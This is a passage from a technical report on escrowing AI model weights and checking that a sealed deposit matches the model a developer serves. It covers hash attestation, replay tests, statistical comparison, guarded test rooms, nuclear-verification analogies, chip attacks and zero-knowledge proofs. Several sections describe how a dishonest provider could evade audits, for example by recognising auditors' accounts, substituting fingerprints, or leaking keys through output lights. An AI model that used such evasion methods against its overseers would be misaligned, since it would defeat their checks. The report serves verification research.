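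Developers don't always tell users about such changes. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a long safety document revealed that the service would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development (Fortune, 2026). Researchers complained, and within two days Anthropic promised to make the restriction visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company admitting that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

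Even without such rules, a service can vary from hour to hour. Wu and colleagues model a hosted service as a random process, because it may switch between server copies, number formats and software. Besides the settings, system prompt and classifiers, an escrow agreement would therefore have to name:

- the plaintext root of every set of weights that answers under the product's name, including each number format;
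- the rules that send requests to other models, and how replies are labelled when that happens;
- the customers and dates covered, since trusted partners may get a different service from the public;
- how soon the developer must report a change.

The agreement should also specify which of the named sets of weights the developer will seal. Otherwise, the developer could seal the most compressed version and truthfully claim that it was in service.

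### Comparing attested hashes

An early proposal relied on the cloud company that hosts the model. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, suggested that the host compare the hash of the weights with an approved one and refuse to run the model if they differ. This does not work if the developer owns the machines. A trusted execution environment could take the host's place:

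1. A server in the live service starts in protected mode, and its chips sign a report of the software they have loaded.
2. A loading program reads the weights in the canonical form and computes the plaintext root, using the same secret salts as the deposit.
3. The chip signs the root together with a random number that the inspectors have just chosen, so that the depositor cannot reuse an old report.
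4. The inspectors check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the root with the one published for the deposit.

Sampled decryption or a proof about the ciphertext then links that root to the sealed file. Without either, a second protected machine would have to decrypt and hash the file.

Some of this matching can already be done. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service whose loader checks the weights, tokenizer and configuration against expected hashes before vLLM can load the model.

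Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that when software is secret, an outsider learns from a matching hash only that something with that hash is running. This is enough for the weights, because the inspectors only want to know whether two hashes are equal. The program that uses the weights is a bigger problem, because it could hash the right file and then load a different one, or pass each request to another server. Imamura suggests running agreed auditing tools on the secret source code inside a protected machine, which would publish only the results and a hash linking them to the program in service. A developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the agreement should specify the tools and settings.

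A developer could also attest one server that runs the sealed weights and answer most customers from other, unattested servers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at start-up, then signs each output together with the model's hash, the input and the system prompt. If a live service did this, a beneficiary could check the signature on every reply it bought.

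In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of this kind of comparison "medium" and estimated that it would take one to four years to develop. The protected mode on NVIDIA's H100 then worked on only one chip at a time, and one chip has far too little memory for a leading model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) has since described systems that attest several chips together and encrypt the links between them. A developer that also uses Google's or Amazon's chips would need comparable reports from those. Scher and Thiergart also doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and physical attacks on protected hardware remain a concern.

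### Replaying recorded replies

An inspector who may run the sealed weights can use replay, which means taking a recorded prompt and reply and checking whether the sealed model would have written the same reply. This does not require protected chips in the live service. Simply repeating the request is unreliable because of rounding differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model given the same input 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, still produced 80 different outputs.

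DiFR ("divergence from reference") accounts for rounding by measuring how far each recorded token is from the one the inspector's copy would have chosen. A model gives every possible next token a score, and many programs, including vLLM, then add a random number to each score and pick the token with the highest total. The random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who has the seed can generate them again.

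Suppose the sealed model scores "cold" at 5.0, "cool" at 4.6 and "bread" at 0.4, and the seed adds 0.2, 0.7 and 1.1. The totals are 5.2, 5.3 and 1.5, so the sealed model picks "cool". The gap between the highest total and the total for the word the live service wrote is zero if it wrote "cool", 0.1 if it wrote "cold" and 3.8 if it wrote "bread". Rounding could explain a gap of 0.1 but not one of 3.8. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on various chips. The sealed model can score a whole recorded reply in one pass, which is much faster than writing a new one.

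Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. DiFR distinguished four-bit weights from the original 16-bit ones with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Smaller changes took more text to detect. For example, detecting that the model's working record of the conversation was stored in eight bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

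The 30-billion-weight model, a mixture of experts, was harder to check. When the test allowed for different chip types, the standard score could not reliably detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Kimi K3 is also a mixture of experts and has over 90 times as many weights, so inspectors would need to measure its normal variation before setting a threshold.

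To replay a reply, the inspector needs the developer to provide the seed, the exact method of choosing tokens, the hidden system prompt and any hidden reasoning that came before the reply. Karvonen and colleagues did not test services that use a draft model to save time. At temperature zero, the model always picks the top-scoring token, so no seed is needed, but a dishonest provider could then serve the right model only for requests at that setting.

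TOPLOC, an earlier method that Karvonen and colleagues describe, compares a model's internal values instead of its choice of tokens. For each sampled position, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer and where they occur, then compresses them into a short fingerprint. The inspector runs the recorded text through a trusted copy and checks that the copy's values are close enough to those in the fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues' own version detected four-bit weights from only two tokens.

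Fingerprints show that a model could have processed the text, but not that it generated it. This is a serious weakness for escrow, because a depositor could generate the replies with its best model, run them through the weaker sealed model, and submit the weaker model's fingerprints. The replay would then match perfectly. DiFR's token test is much harder to fool this way, because the weaker model would often have generated different words with the same seed.

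### Comparing samples of text

Attestation and replay both need the developer's cooperation in the live service. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that customers could not on their own adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. Statistical tests are easier for outsiders to use because they need only ordinary replies from the service.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of replies to the same prompts. They count how many positions in two replies contain the same token, then calculate:

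average matches within collection A + average matches within collection B − 2 × average matches between A and B.

If both collections come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To check whether a larger result could be due to chance, the auditor pools the replies, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates the result. The auditor repeats this many times, with a new random division each time.

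With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but caught only about 75% of switches between some closely related ones. Gao and colleagues also checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

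A difference in outputs doesn't prove that the sealed weights are wrong. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compare models by asking them for random numbers, because the distribution of answers varies from model to model. Their test flagged a difference in 14 of 15 pairs of companies supposedly serving the same model. They attribute this to differences in number formats and kernels.

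*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to ignore harmless differences. It measures how unlikely each reply is under a trusted copy of the model, adjusts the temperature to suit the whole batch, and counts the replies that still look very unlikely. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting it never detected replies from an older model of the same size, and even when that model wrote 25% of the replies, it detected them only 7% of the time. A dishonest depositor might seal an older model. Every live reply would then come from a different model than the sealed one, which ought to be easier to detect, but the published tests stop at 25%.

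Wu and colleagues designed Ventor-QTest to detect intermittent faults. It sends some prompts repeatedly to compare how often different answers appear, and separately requests long sequences to measure how far the worst runs depart from the reference. In their tests of seven services, large departures in the worst runs, which an average alone could miss, coincided with lower success on long programming tasks.

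All of these tests need replies or token probabilities from a trusted copy, because text doesn't reliably show which weights produced it. An auditor can run its own copy of an open-weight model. Chan and colleagues concluded that an outsider can do little with a closed model if only the developer has the final weights. With an escrow, inspectors could run the sealed copy under agreed limits.

### When the developer recognises the auditor

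A dishonest hosting company would normally serve the genuine model to suspected auditors and a cheaper one to everyone else. A dishonest depositor that had sealed a weak model would instead serve that weak model to suspected auditors, so that the replies they received matched the deposit. Other customers would still get the stronger model and notice no change.

Wu and colleagues explain that a provider can recognise questions from a public test list by looking them up. A secret list works for longer, but it can leak, and the provider may learn to recognise the type of question.

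Providers can also treat some accounts differently. OpenAI tells customers that extra safety checks on some cybersecurity and biology requests may depend on recent account activity. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how repeated warnings could lead OpenAI's programming tool to send all of an account's requests to a less capable model. Even an honest developer could disrupt an audit by accident. Anthropic's classifiers look for attempts to copy Fable 5 by distillation, and they might flag thousands of repetitive test questions as such an attempt.

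### An audit with undisclosed accounts

The best defence is to buy replies as an ordinary customer. The agreement should explicitly allow this, since undisclosed testing might otherwise break the developer's terms of service. An audit could go as follows:

1. The depositor publishes the deposit's roots and promises to keep the same model in service for two weeks.
2. The beneficiary uses ten accounts that ordinary companies and universities opened months earlier. Each sends the same 25 questions once, mixed in with its normal work.
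3. The account holders record each reply, its time and request number, and the model named in the response. They discard refusals and replies from other models, and replace them with answers to spare questions.
4. The beneficiary publishes a hash of the 250 replies so that it cannot alter them later.
5. Inspectors take the questions and replies to a protected site. A machine there decrypts the deposit, checks its plaintext root, and answers each question ten times with the declared system prompt and settings.
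6. The machine compares the two collections and releases only the result.

Suppose, in the first 50 tokens, two live replies to the same question match at 6.0 positions on average, two sealed replies match at 6.2, and a live and a sealed reply match at 4.9. The result is 6.0 + 6.2 − 2 × 4.9 = 2.4. The machine shuffles the replies 10,000 times. If only 40 shuffles give 2.4 or more, a gap this large would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time, and the deposit fails the test.

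The inspectors should then look for innocent explanations, such as a wrong template or a different number format, and repeat the test after correcting any such errors. The developer could also use the request numbers to confirm that the replies are real, but this would reveal the accounts, so the next audit would need new ones.

A pass would be weaker evidence. If the test detects a closely related model 75% of the time, a single audit would miss it 25% of the time, but three independent audits with new questions would all miss it only about 1.6% of the time. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest deposit would fail at least one of the three audits about 14% of the time, so under the agreement, a first failure should be grounds for another test.

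The accounts have to stay secret for the audit to work. If the developer recognises a fraction *r* of them and serves those the sealed weak model, the expected result is multiplied by (1 − *r*)². Recognising five of the ten accounts would reduce the 2.4 in the example to 0.6, and recognising nine would reduce it to 0.024, which would be almost undetectable. The beneficiary can check for this without access to the deposit, by using the same test to compare replies from an embassy's openly registered account with those from an undisclosed one.

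Whoever runs the check should buy access to the model from the developer or an established cloud company, because a mismatch found through an unofficial reseller might be the reseller's fault. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of the services failed a check of the model's identity.

The public service also limits what the audit can compare. Fable 5 blocks many requests about cybersecurity, so few public replies would directly test whether a depositor had weakened that ability in the sealed copy. The change might still affect replies on other subjects. When Gao and colleagues lightly retrained a Llama model on computer code, their test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. A more direct check would need replies from a customer with fewer restrictions, such as one of the trusted partners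 that can use Mythos 5.

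## Can the sealed model be test-run without being released?

Someone has to run the sealed copy to compare its replies with the live model's, or to test directly whether it works. Running it requires an unencrypted copy of the weights, as Anthropic notes in a paper on confidential inference, so the two sides have to agree on where that copy will exist, who can access it and how they will destroy it.

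### A test run in a closed room

The simplest solution is a guarded room that nothing leaves except an agreed result. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust, and argue that physical access can often replace technical safeguards that are not ready yet. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the room would need only a server or two. A run could go as follows:

1. The two sides buy three identical AI servers and three identical ordinary servers from a commercial supplier. A joint random draw picks one of each to use, one of each for the depositor to take apart, and one of each for the inspectors to take apart.
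2. Guards search everyone who enters. The room blocks radio signals and has no data cable to the outside. Its only output is a row of 20 lights that both sides can see.
3. A custodian brings in the ciphertext on a new drive, and the inspectors check it against the ciphertext root.
4. The custodians enter their key shares into the ordinary server. It decrypts the deposit, checks the plaintext root, and sends the weights and software to the AI server over a link that carries data in one direction only.
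5. Technicians who do not work for the depositor install the model using only the deposited files.
6. The AI server runs the acceptance test and turns on a light for each part that the model passes.
7. Both sides sign a record of the lights. They cut the power, which clears the working memory, and shred every drive. If the depositor insists, they shred the chips too. At $50,000 a chip, an eight-chip server would cost about $400,000 to replace.

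The separate server in step 4 protects the key. Twenty lights can release at most 20 bits per run, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion, but the master key has only 256. If one server held the key and also ran a test program written by the beneficiary, a few hidden instructions could reveal the key through the lights in 13 runs. A beneficiary that stores the ciphertext could then decrypt the model on its own computers. The depositor should also read the test program beforehand, and the agreement should limit the number of runs.

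### How each side could still cheat

A depositor could hide a second, better model among the deposited software and have that one answer the questions. Inspectors can make this difficult by comparing every file with the inventory and confirming that the server loads the weights they have just hashed. The depositor could also tamper with one of the three AI servers before one is drawn for the test. The altered server would have a one in three chance of being chosen, so a cautious beneficiary would want more than three. Testing in a closed room does not solve the separate problems of sandbagging and backdoors.

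The obvious way for the beneficiary to cheat is to steal the model during the run. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so the depositor relies more on searches and guards than on encryption while the model is running. Inspectors who read the model's replies could also remember useful ones, which is a reason to have a program grade the replies instead.

Either side could dispute the result. A beneficiary might report a false failure to get another run, and a depositor might blame a real failure on the servers. The shared lights show both sides the result. To find the cause of a failure, the two sides could keep an encrypted log of the run, split its key between them, and read the log only inside the room.

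### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Since the 1990s, weapons scientists have worked on the similar problem of how to let an inspector confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a case study for AI agreements, finds the comparison reasonable because nuclear and AI agreements must both protect sensitive information and withstand well-resourced cheats. It adds that states are probably less willing to accept costly checks on AI, at least for now.

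The usual tool is an information barrier, a machine that takes detailed secret measurements but displays only whether the object passed. Glaser, Barak and Goldston distinguish two checks on such a machine in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. The owner checks that it leaks no secrets ("certification"), and the inspector checks that its measurements are genuine ("authentication"). Authentication is difficult because the machine usually stays with the owner between inspections.

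The Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), developed this approach from 1996 to 2002. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, explains that the three parties settled for checking whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. These properties were simpler to verify than whether the object was a warhead. The final report found no technical obstacle to inspections, but the Bush and Putin governments were less interested than their predecessors, and the project ended without an agreement in force. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, a summary from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, is less positive than the final report and lists the authentication of instruments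 among the unresolved issues.

Russian scientists later built a full information barrier, AVNG, under a contract between US and Russian nuclear laboratories. They demonstrated it to American observers over three days in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues describe the demonstration in *AVNG System Demonstration*. The machine had an open mode, in which it measured plutonium samples of known composition and displayed all its data, and a secure mode, in which it showed only red and green lights. The team also measured a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium, opened a door during a secure run, and cut the power. The lights were right every time, and the machine shut itself down when something went wrong.

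The Americans were not allowed into the secure area, so they watched on video. To check that the recordings were fresh, they handed over unpredictable objects each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's video. Much of their confidence came from earlier work. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, reports that the two countries wrote the specifications together and reviewed the design over several years. The computer that took the measurements also could not detect which mode the machine was in, so it could not behave correctly only in open mode.

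A closed room for AI models could copy this. The technicians would first run an open-weight model and display everything, so both sides could compare the results with published ones. Next, they would run a damaged version of the same model, which should fail. Finally, they would run the sealed model with only the lights showing.

Britain and Norway rehearsed a nuclear inspection at a British weapons site in 2010, with Norwegians playing inspectors visiting a fictional nuclear-armed country. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts withheld building plans and would not discuss how their containers were made. The inspectors left unsure how the site worked and could not rule out that the hosts might fool the radiation detector. The two countries concluded that the parties should negotiate detailed procedures long before a visit. They also built an information barrier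 together and tested it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, but still described it as a research tool in 2015.

Test-running the sealed model is difficult partly because nobody can fully inspect a modern chip. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with no digital electronics. It has about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to X-ray, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. The device could tell highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. A leading AI model needs chips with billions of transistors, so this approach cannot make the AI server trustworthy, but it could work for the row of lights, which needs only a few simple parts. If the room blocks every other way for information to leave, the depositor does not have to trust the server to keep the model secret.

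### A warhead test that records nothing secret

Glaser and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting secret data at all. In their illustration, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts those. If the two totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob cannot tell what that number was. If Alice had rigged a pair, Bob would probably find it among the nine he counted, as with cut-and-choose.

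In the warhead version, neutrons pass through the object and detectors take the place of the buckets. The owner preloads each detector with the opposite of the image that a genuine warhead should produce. If the object is genuine, the image and the preload add up to the same count everywhere, and the inspector sees a blank picture. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of four cheats using stacks of metal cubes. Three were unmistakable. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was borderline and would have needed more measurements.

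The inspector randomly chooses which preloaded detectors to use with each object. Suppose there are ten objects, one of them a fake for which the owner has preloaded matching detectors, and each test misses 10% of mismatches. The inspector pairs the fake with its matching detectors 10% of the time, and the fake passes. In the other 90% of cases, the test misses the mismatch one time in ten, which adds 9%, so the owner's cheating succeeds 19% of the time. Repeating the test lowers this chance.

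A panel at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, liked the inspector's last-minute choice but noted that the test shows only that the objects are alike (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*). Unless the inspector can compare them with a warhead known to be real, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile, they could all be equivalent to an empty container. For the same reason, sealed copies of a model need to be checked against a reference from the live service.

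Comparing two models is much easier than comparing two warheads, because inspectors can check that the hashes match instead of taking neutron measurements. They can also run a model during an inspection, whereas they can't detonate a warhead to test it. But weights can be copied, so an inspector who leaves with them has a working model, while one who glimpses a warhead's design would still have to find plutonium and build the weapon.

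### Running the test on protected chips

A trusted execution environment could replace some of the guards. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other:

1. A protected machine starts from a published software image, creates a pair of keys, and signs an attestation covering the image and the public key.
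2. The developer checks that the image is the approved one, then encrypts the weights so that only this machine can read them. The auditor does the same with the test program and questions.
3. The machine runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. It signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.

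Every session starts with blank memory. In an escrow, the custodians would follow the developer's rule in step 2 and release the key only to a machine running approved code.

The prototype ran on an ordinary processor, so it was slow. With a compressed Llama model of eight billion weights, it produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as an unprotected one. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% on the GPU, partly because of the compression. An acceptance test should therefore use the exact files in the deposit, even if a smaller version would fit the protected machine better.

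### Attacks on protected chips

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that let someone with physical access to a server and some inexpensive electronics defeat the protection on Intel or AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that one of the attacks, TEE.fail, also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on those processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company's products are not meant to withstand such physical attacks. AMD took the same view, and according to SC Media neither company planned a fix. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, explains that Intel cannot repair its memory encryption with a software update.

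Two new attacks appeared in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a physical attack on current Intel and AMD systems that can forge attestations on Intel's. *Mior* (2026) described a software-only attack on AMD's protected machines. In November, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*), but these are not the server processors that the researchers attacked.

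For an escrow, these attacks matter most if the protected machine is in the depositor's own building, because the depositor could then forge an attestation for a test that never took place. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that even when an attestation is genuine, an attacker can divert the user's connection to a compromised machine while the user checks a legitimate one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) traces this to a protocol that checks which software is running but not where.

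A guarded room largely solves both problems, because everyone can see the machine, so nobody can open it unobserved. The protected chip then adds a second barrier against theft by people in the room. Running the test on several manufacturers' chips would make the result harder to fake, but Schnabl and colleagues warn that breaking any one of the chips would leak the secrets. Since a leaked model cannot be recalled, most depositors would probably prefer a single type of chip and better guards.

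### What the acceptance test should contain

The agreement should fix the tests and pass marks before sealing. A reasonable version has four parts:

| Part | What happens in the room | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Technicians install the model on a server with empty drives, following the deposited instructions | It answers a first question within 24 hours |
| Speed | The server handles an agreed number of sessions at once | 90% of the declared tokens per second |
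| Reference replies | The server scores stored replies from the genuine model | Differences no larger than in honest runs on the same type of chip |
| New tasks | The model attempts tasks it has not seen, in several subjects | A set score in each subject |

If loading fails because a file is missing, the depositor can add the file, but it must then publish new roots and repeat the whole test. Otherwise the version that passed would differ from the version in escrow.

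The beneficiaries should write the new tasks and keep them secret until the depositor has published the deposit's roots. The depositor's staff can then read the tasks in the room to check that none would extract secrets, but by then it is too late to prepare the model for them. The next deposit will need new tasks, since these will no longer be secret.

### How many tasks distinguish 80% from 75%?

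Scores vary by chance. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on 500 questions in three set-ups and got 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. If a model's true success rate is *p*, its score on *n* tasks typically differs from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error. For *p* = 80% and *n* = 500, this is 1.8 percentage points, and 95% of scores fall within about 3.5 points of the true rate.

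Suppose the depositor promises a model that solves 80% of programming tasks, and the beneficiary wants to reject one that solves only 75%. A pass mark of 77.6% makes the two possible mistakes, failing the good model and passing the bad one, about equally likely. To keep each below 5%, the pass mark has to be 1.645 standard errors from both rates, which requires

*n* = (1.645 × (√(0.80 × 0.20) + √(0.75 × 0.25)) / 0.05)² ≈ 751 tasks.

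| Tasks | 95% margin of error at a true rate of 80% | Chance of each mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 27% |
| 500 | ±3.5 points | 9% |
| 750 | ±2.9 points | 5% |
| 1,500 | ±2.0 points | 1% |

With 750 tasks, the model would need 582 correct answers. The tasks should all be different. Running 75 tasks ten times each would produce as many answers, but the score would depend heavily on which 75 the beneficiary happened to choose.

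This assumes that the 80% is already well established. If the beneficiary also has to measure the live service, each model needs about 1,500 tasks when the two attempt different ones. If both attempt the same tasks, and one succeeds where the other fails on 15% of them, about 650 are enough. The beneficiary should send the tasks to the live service only after the roots are published, and through undisclosed accounts.

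Testing several subjects makes a genuine model more likely to fail one by chance. With five subjects and a 5% chance of failing each, it would fail at least one about 23% of the time. Lowering the chance to 1% each reduces this to about 5%, but the test then needs 7,500 tasks. If each task takes 20,000 tokens and the server generates 2,000 tokens per second in total, the test takes just under a day. The Attestable Audits prototype would take about two and a half years to run the same test.

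## What can zero-knowledge proofs show about a model nobody may inspect?

Testing the sealed model in a closed room requires decrypting the weights, and the depositor has to trust the guards. With a zero-knowledge proof, the depositor could run the test in its own data centre and still convince beneficiaries that it used the sealed model. The proof shows only that the committed weights produce a particular output from a particular input. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes an exchange in which the provider publishes a commitment to its weights, an auditor supplies an input, and the provider returns the output with a proof, without giving the auditor the weights.

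### Turning the model into whole numbers

Zero-knowledge proofs work on whole numbers, while chips normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can change the results. The depositor therefore converts the model into an integer version in which every step has exactly one right answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system that rounds the inputs of most matrix multiplications to eight bits and replaces functions such as the exponential with lookup tables.

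To save time, Sable keeps only remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion. If the prime were 7, 3 × 5 would leave a remainder of 1, so a dishonest depositor could pass off 1 as the answer instead of 15. Sable therefore also has to prove that the numbers in each step are too small to wrap around in this way.

The depositor then commits to the weights and the intermediate values. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, that record contains about 600 billion numbers.

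### Checking a matrix product by hand

Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices. Suppose the secret weights are 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second, and the inputs are 5 and 6. The outputs are 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39. An inspector can check them without seeing the weights by using the sumcheck protocol:

1. The inspector picks a random number, say 10, and combines the outputs into 17 + 10 × 39 = 407. Combining the rows of weights in the same way gives 31 and 42, so the depositor now has to show that 31 × 5 + 42 × 6 = 407.
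2. The depositor draws a line through each pair of numbers. The line 31 + 11*t* equals 31 at *t* = 0 and 42 at *t* = 1, and 5 + *t* does the same for the inputs. The depositor multiplies the lines and sends the result, *g*(*t*) = 155 + 86*t* + 11*t*².
3. The inspector checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 155 + 252 = 407.
4. The inspector picks another random number, say *t* = 3. Since *g*(3) = 512 and the input line is at 8, the weight line must be at 64.
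5. The depositor uses the commitment to prove that (−2 × 1) + (3 × 2) + (−20 × 3) + (30 × 4) = 64. The multipliers −2, 3, −20 and 30 depend only on the inspector's two random numbers.

If the depositor claimed 40 instead of 39, the total in step 1 would be 417 and the depositor would have to send a different curve. Two different curves of this type meet at no more than two points, and Sable picks *t* from about 2¹²⁴ values, so the false curve would almost certainly fail at step 4.

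A real matrix might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat 13 times, halving the number of terms each time. The inspector checks 13 short formulas and one weighted sum instead of doing 67 million multiplications. In a zero-knowledge version, the depositor also masks the formulas with random numbers so that the formulas reveal nothing about the weights.

### Lookup tables for the other steps

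Some steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, are awkward to express as sums and products. For these, the depositor shows that every value it used appears in a public table. Wang's tables have 65,536 entries each.

Suppose the table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the computation used 4, 4 and 9. The depositor first commits to how often it used each entry: zero times, twice and once. The inspector then picks a random number, say 10, and compares two sums:

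- from the values used: 1/(10 − 4) + 1/(10 − 4) + 1/(10 − 9) = 1⅓
- from the counts: 0/(10 − 1) + 2/(10 − 4) + 1/(10 − 9) = 1⅓

Using a 5 would have added 1/5 to the first sum, and counts fixed in advance would almost never make up the difference. Remainders cause a problem here too, because a false value would count as zero if the number of times it was used equalled the prime. A 16,384-token proof needs about 700 billion lookups, so Solberg splits them into groups of at most about a billion.

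The proof also shows that each layer's output is the next layer's input. The depositor takes the random numbers from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, so no live inspector is needed. Anyone can check the finished proof, even years later.

### How quickly the cost has fallen

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took around 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with up to 13 billion weights, according to Anchuri and colleagues. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 system that needed 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a model with eight billion weights.

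Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype, on 2 November. In tests on Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts with 400.7 billion weights, FlashProve hides the weights and processes about 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes the speed to three choices: the work depends on the roughly 17 billion weights that each token uses, the system proves many requests together, and it streams the weights from ordinary memory, so a single GPU is enough.

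By default, FlashProve proves about one token every nine seconds, far slower than its figure of 111 tokens per second suggests. It handles text in windows of up to 1,024 tokens and, for each window, proves only the token that the model would choose next. A batch of 24 windows takes about 224 seconds.

Sable proves a whole reply, including its length and any random choices of token. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, took 92.5 seconds on one workstation GPU and cost about 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs do not hide the weights, so Solberg intends them for open-weight models. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and it accepts a truncated reply as complete.

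| System | Largest model in the main test | Time | Hides the weights? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | about 15 minutes | Yes | Slow |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | 224 seconds for 24 windows | Yes | One proved token per window by default |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | Proof of 135 MiB that leaks weights |
| FlashProve-Next | 4 billion | 450 seconds for a 0.6-billion-weight model | Yes, though part of the argument is unfinished | Tolerates errors in just under half of the work |
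| Anchuri and colleagues | 7 billion | milliseconds | No | Detects a different model, not every wrong step |

Proving still takes far more GPU time than running a model. Razzaq puts FlashProve's GPU time at 70 to 95 times that of ordinary service, and Solberg puts Sable's at 41 to 50 times. A developer that used FlashProve for just 1% of its traffic would need almost as much GPU time for the proofs as for serving all its customers.

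### Proving only a sample of the work

FlashProve-Next, by Song, lets the service run the model in floating point as usual, without converting it to integers. A small program records intermediate values during the run. After the reply is complete, the provider commits to the record, and a hash picks random blocks of the computation to check. Each block must match a reference calculation to within an agreed rounding error. Every check starts from the recorded inputs, so rounding errors do not build up from one layer to the next.

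By default, the sample is only large enough to catch a fault that affects at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens. If half the blocks are bad, the probability that 105 random checks all miss the fault is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. There are three kinds of check, each run 105 times, for a total of 315. Catching a fault that affects only 10% takes 2,073 checks in total and about 6.6 times as much work.

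Song chose the default to catch companies that cut costs, for example by switching to a cheaper model. A 50% tolerance is more worrying in an escrow, because a depositor could seal a weak model and, in each live reply, replace just under half of the tokens with a stronger model's. The replies would be better than the sealed model's own, and the proofs would still pass.

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the work further. Their inspector picks one number in the model's output and recomputes it from the numbers that fed into it. The inspector then picks one of those at random and repeats the check, continuing back to the input. Checking isolated numbers works less well because two models' internal values tend to differ mainly in the later layers. In tests on Llama-2-7B, attempts to forge a convincing record failed, but the experiments do not rule out cleverer forgeries. The inspector also sees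 some of the model's weights and internal values unencrypted.

*Maverick* (2026), a paper unrelated to the Llama model's developers, describes a scheme in which the customer does most of the checking. The server only runs the model, while the customer stores 3.3 GB of data for checking Llama 4. Of that data, 2.1 GB is the embedding table, which is part of the model's weights, so a developer with a secret model is unlikely to agree to share it.

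### Linking live replies to the deposit

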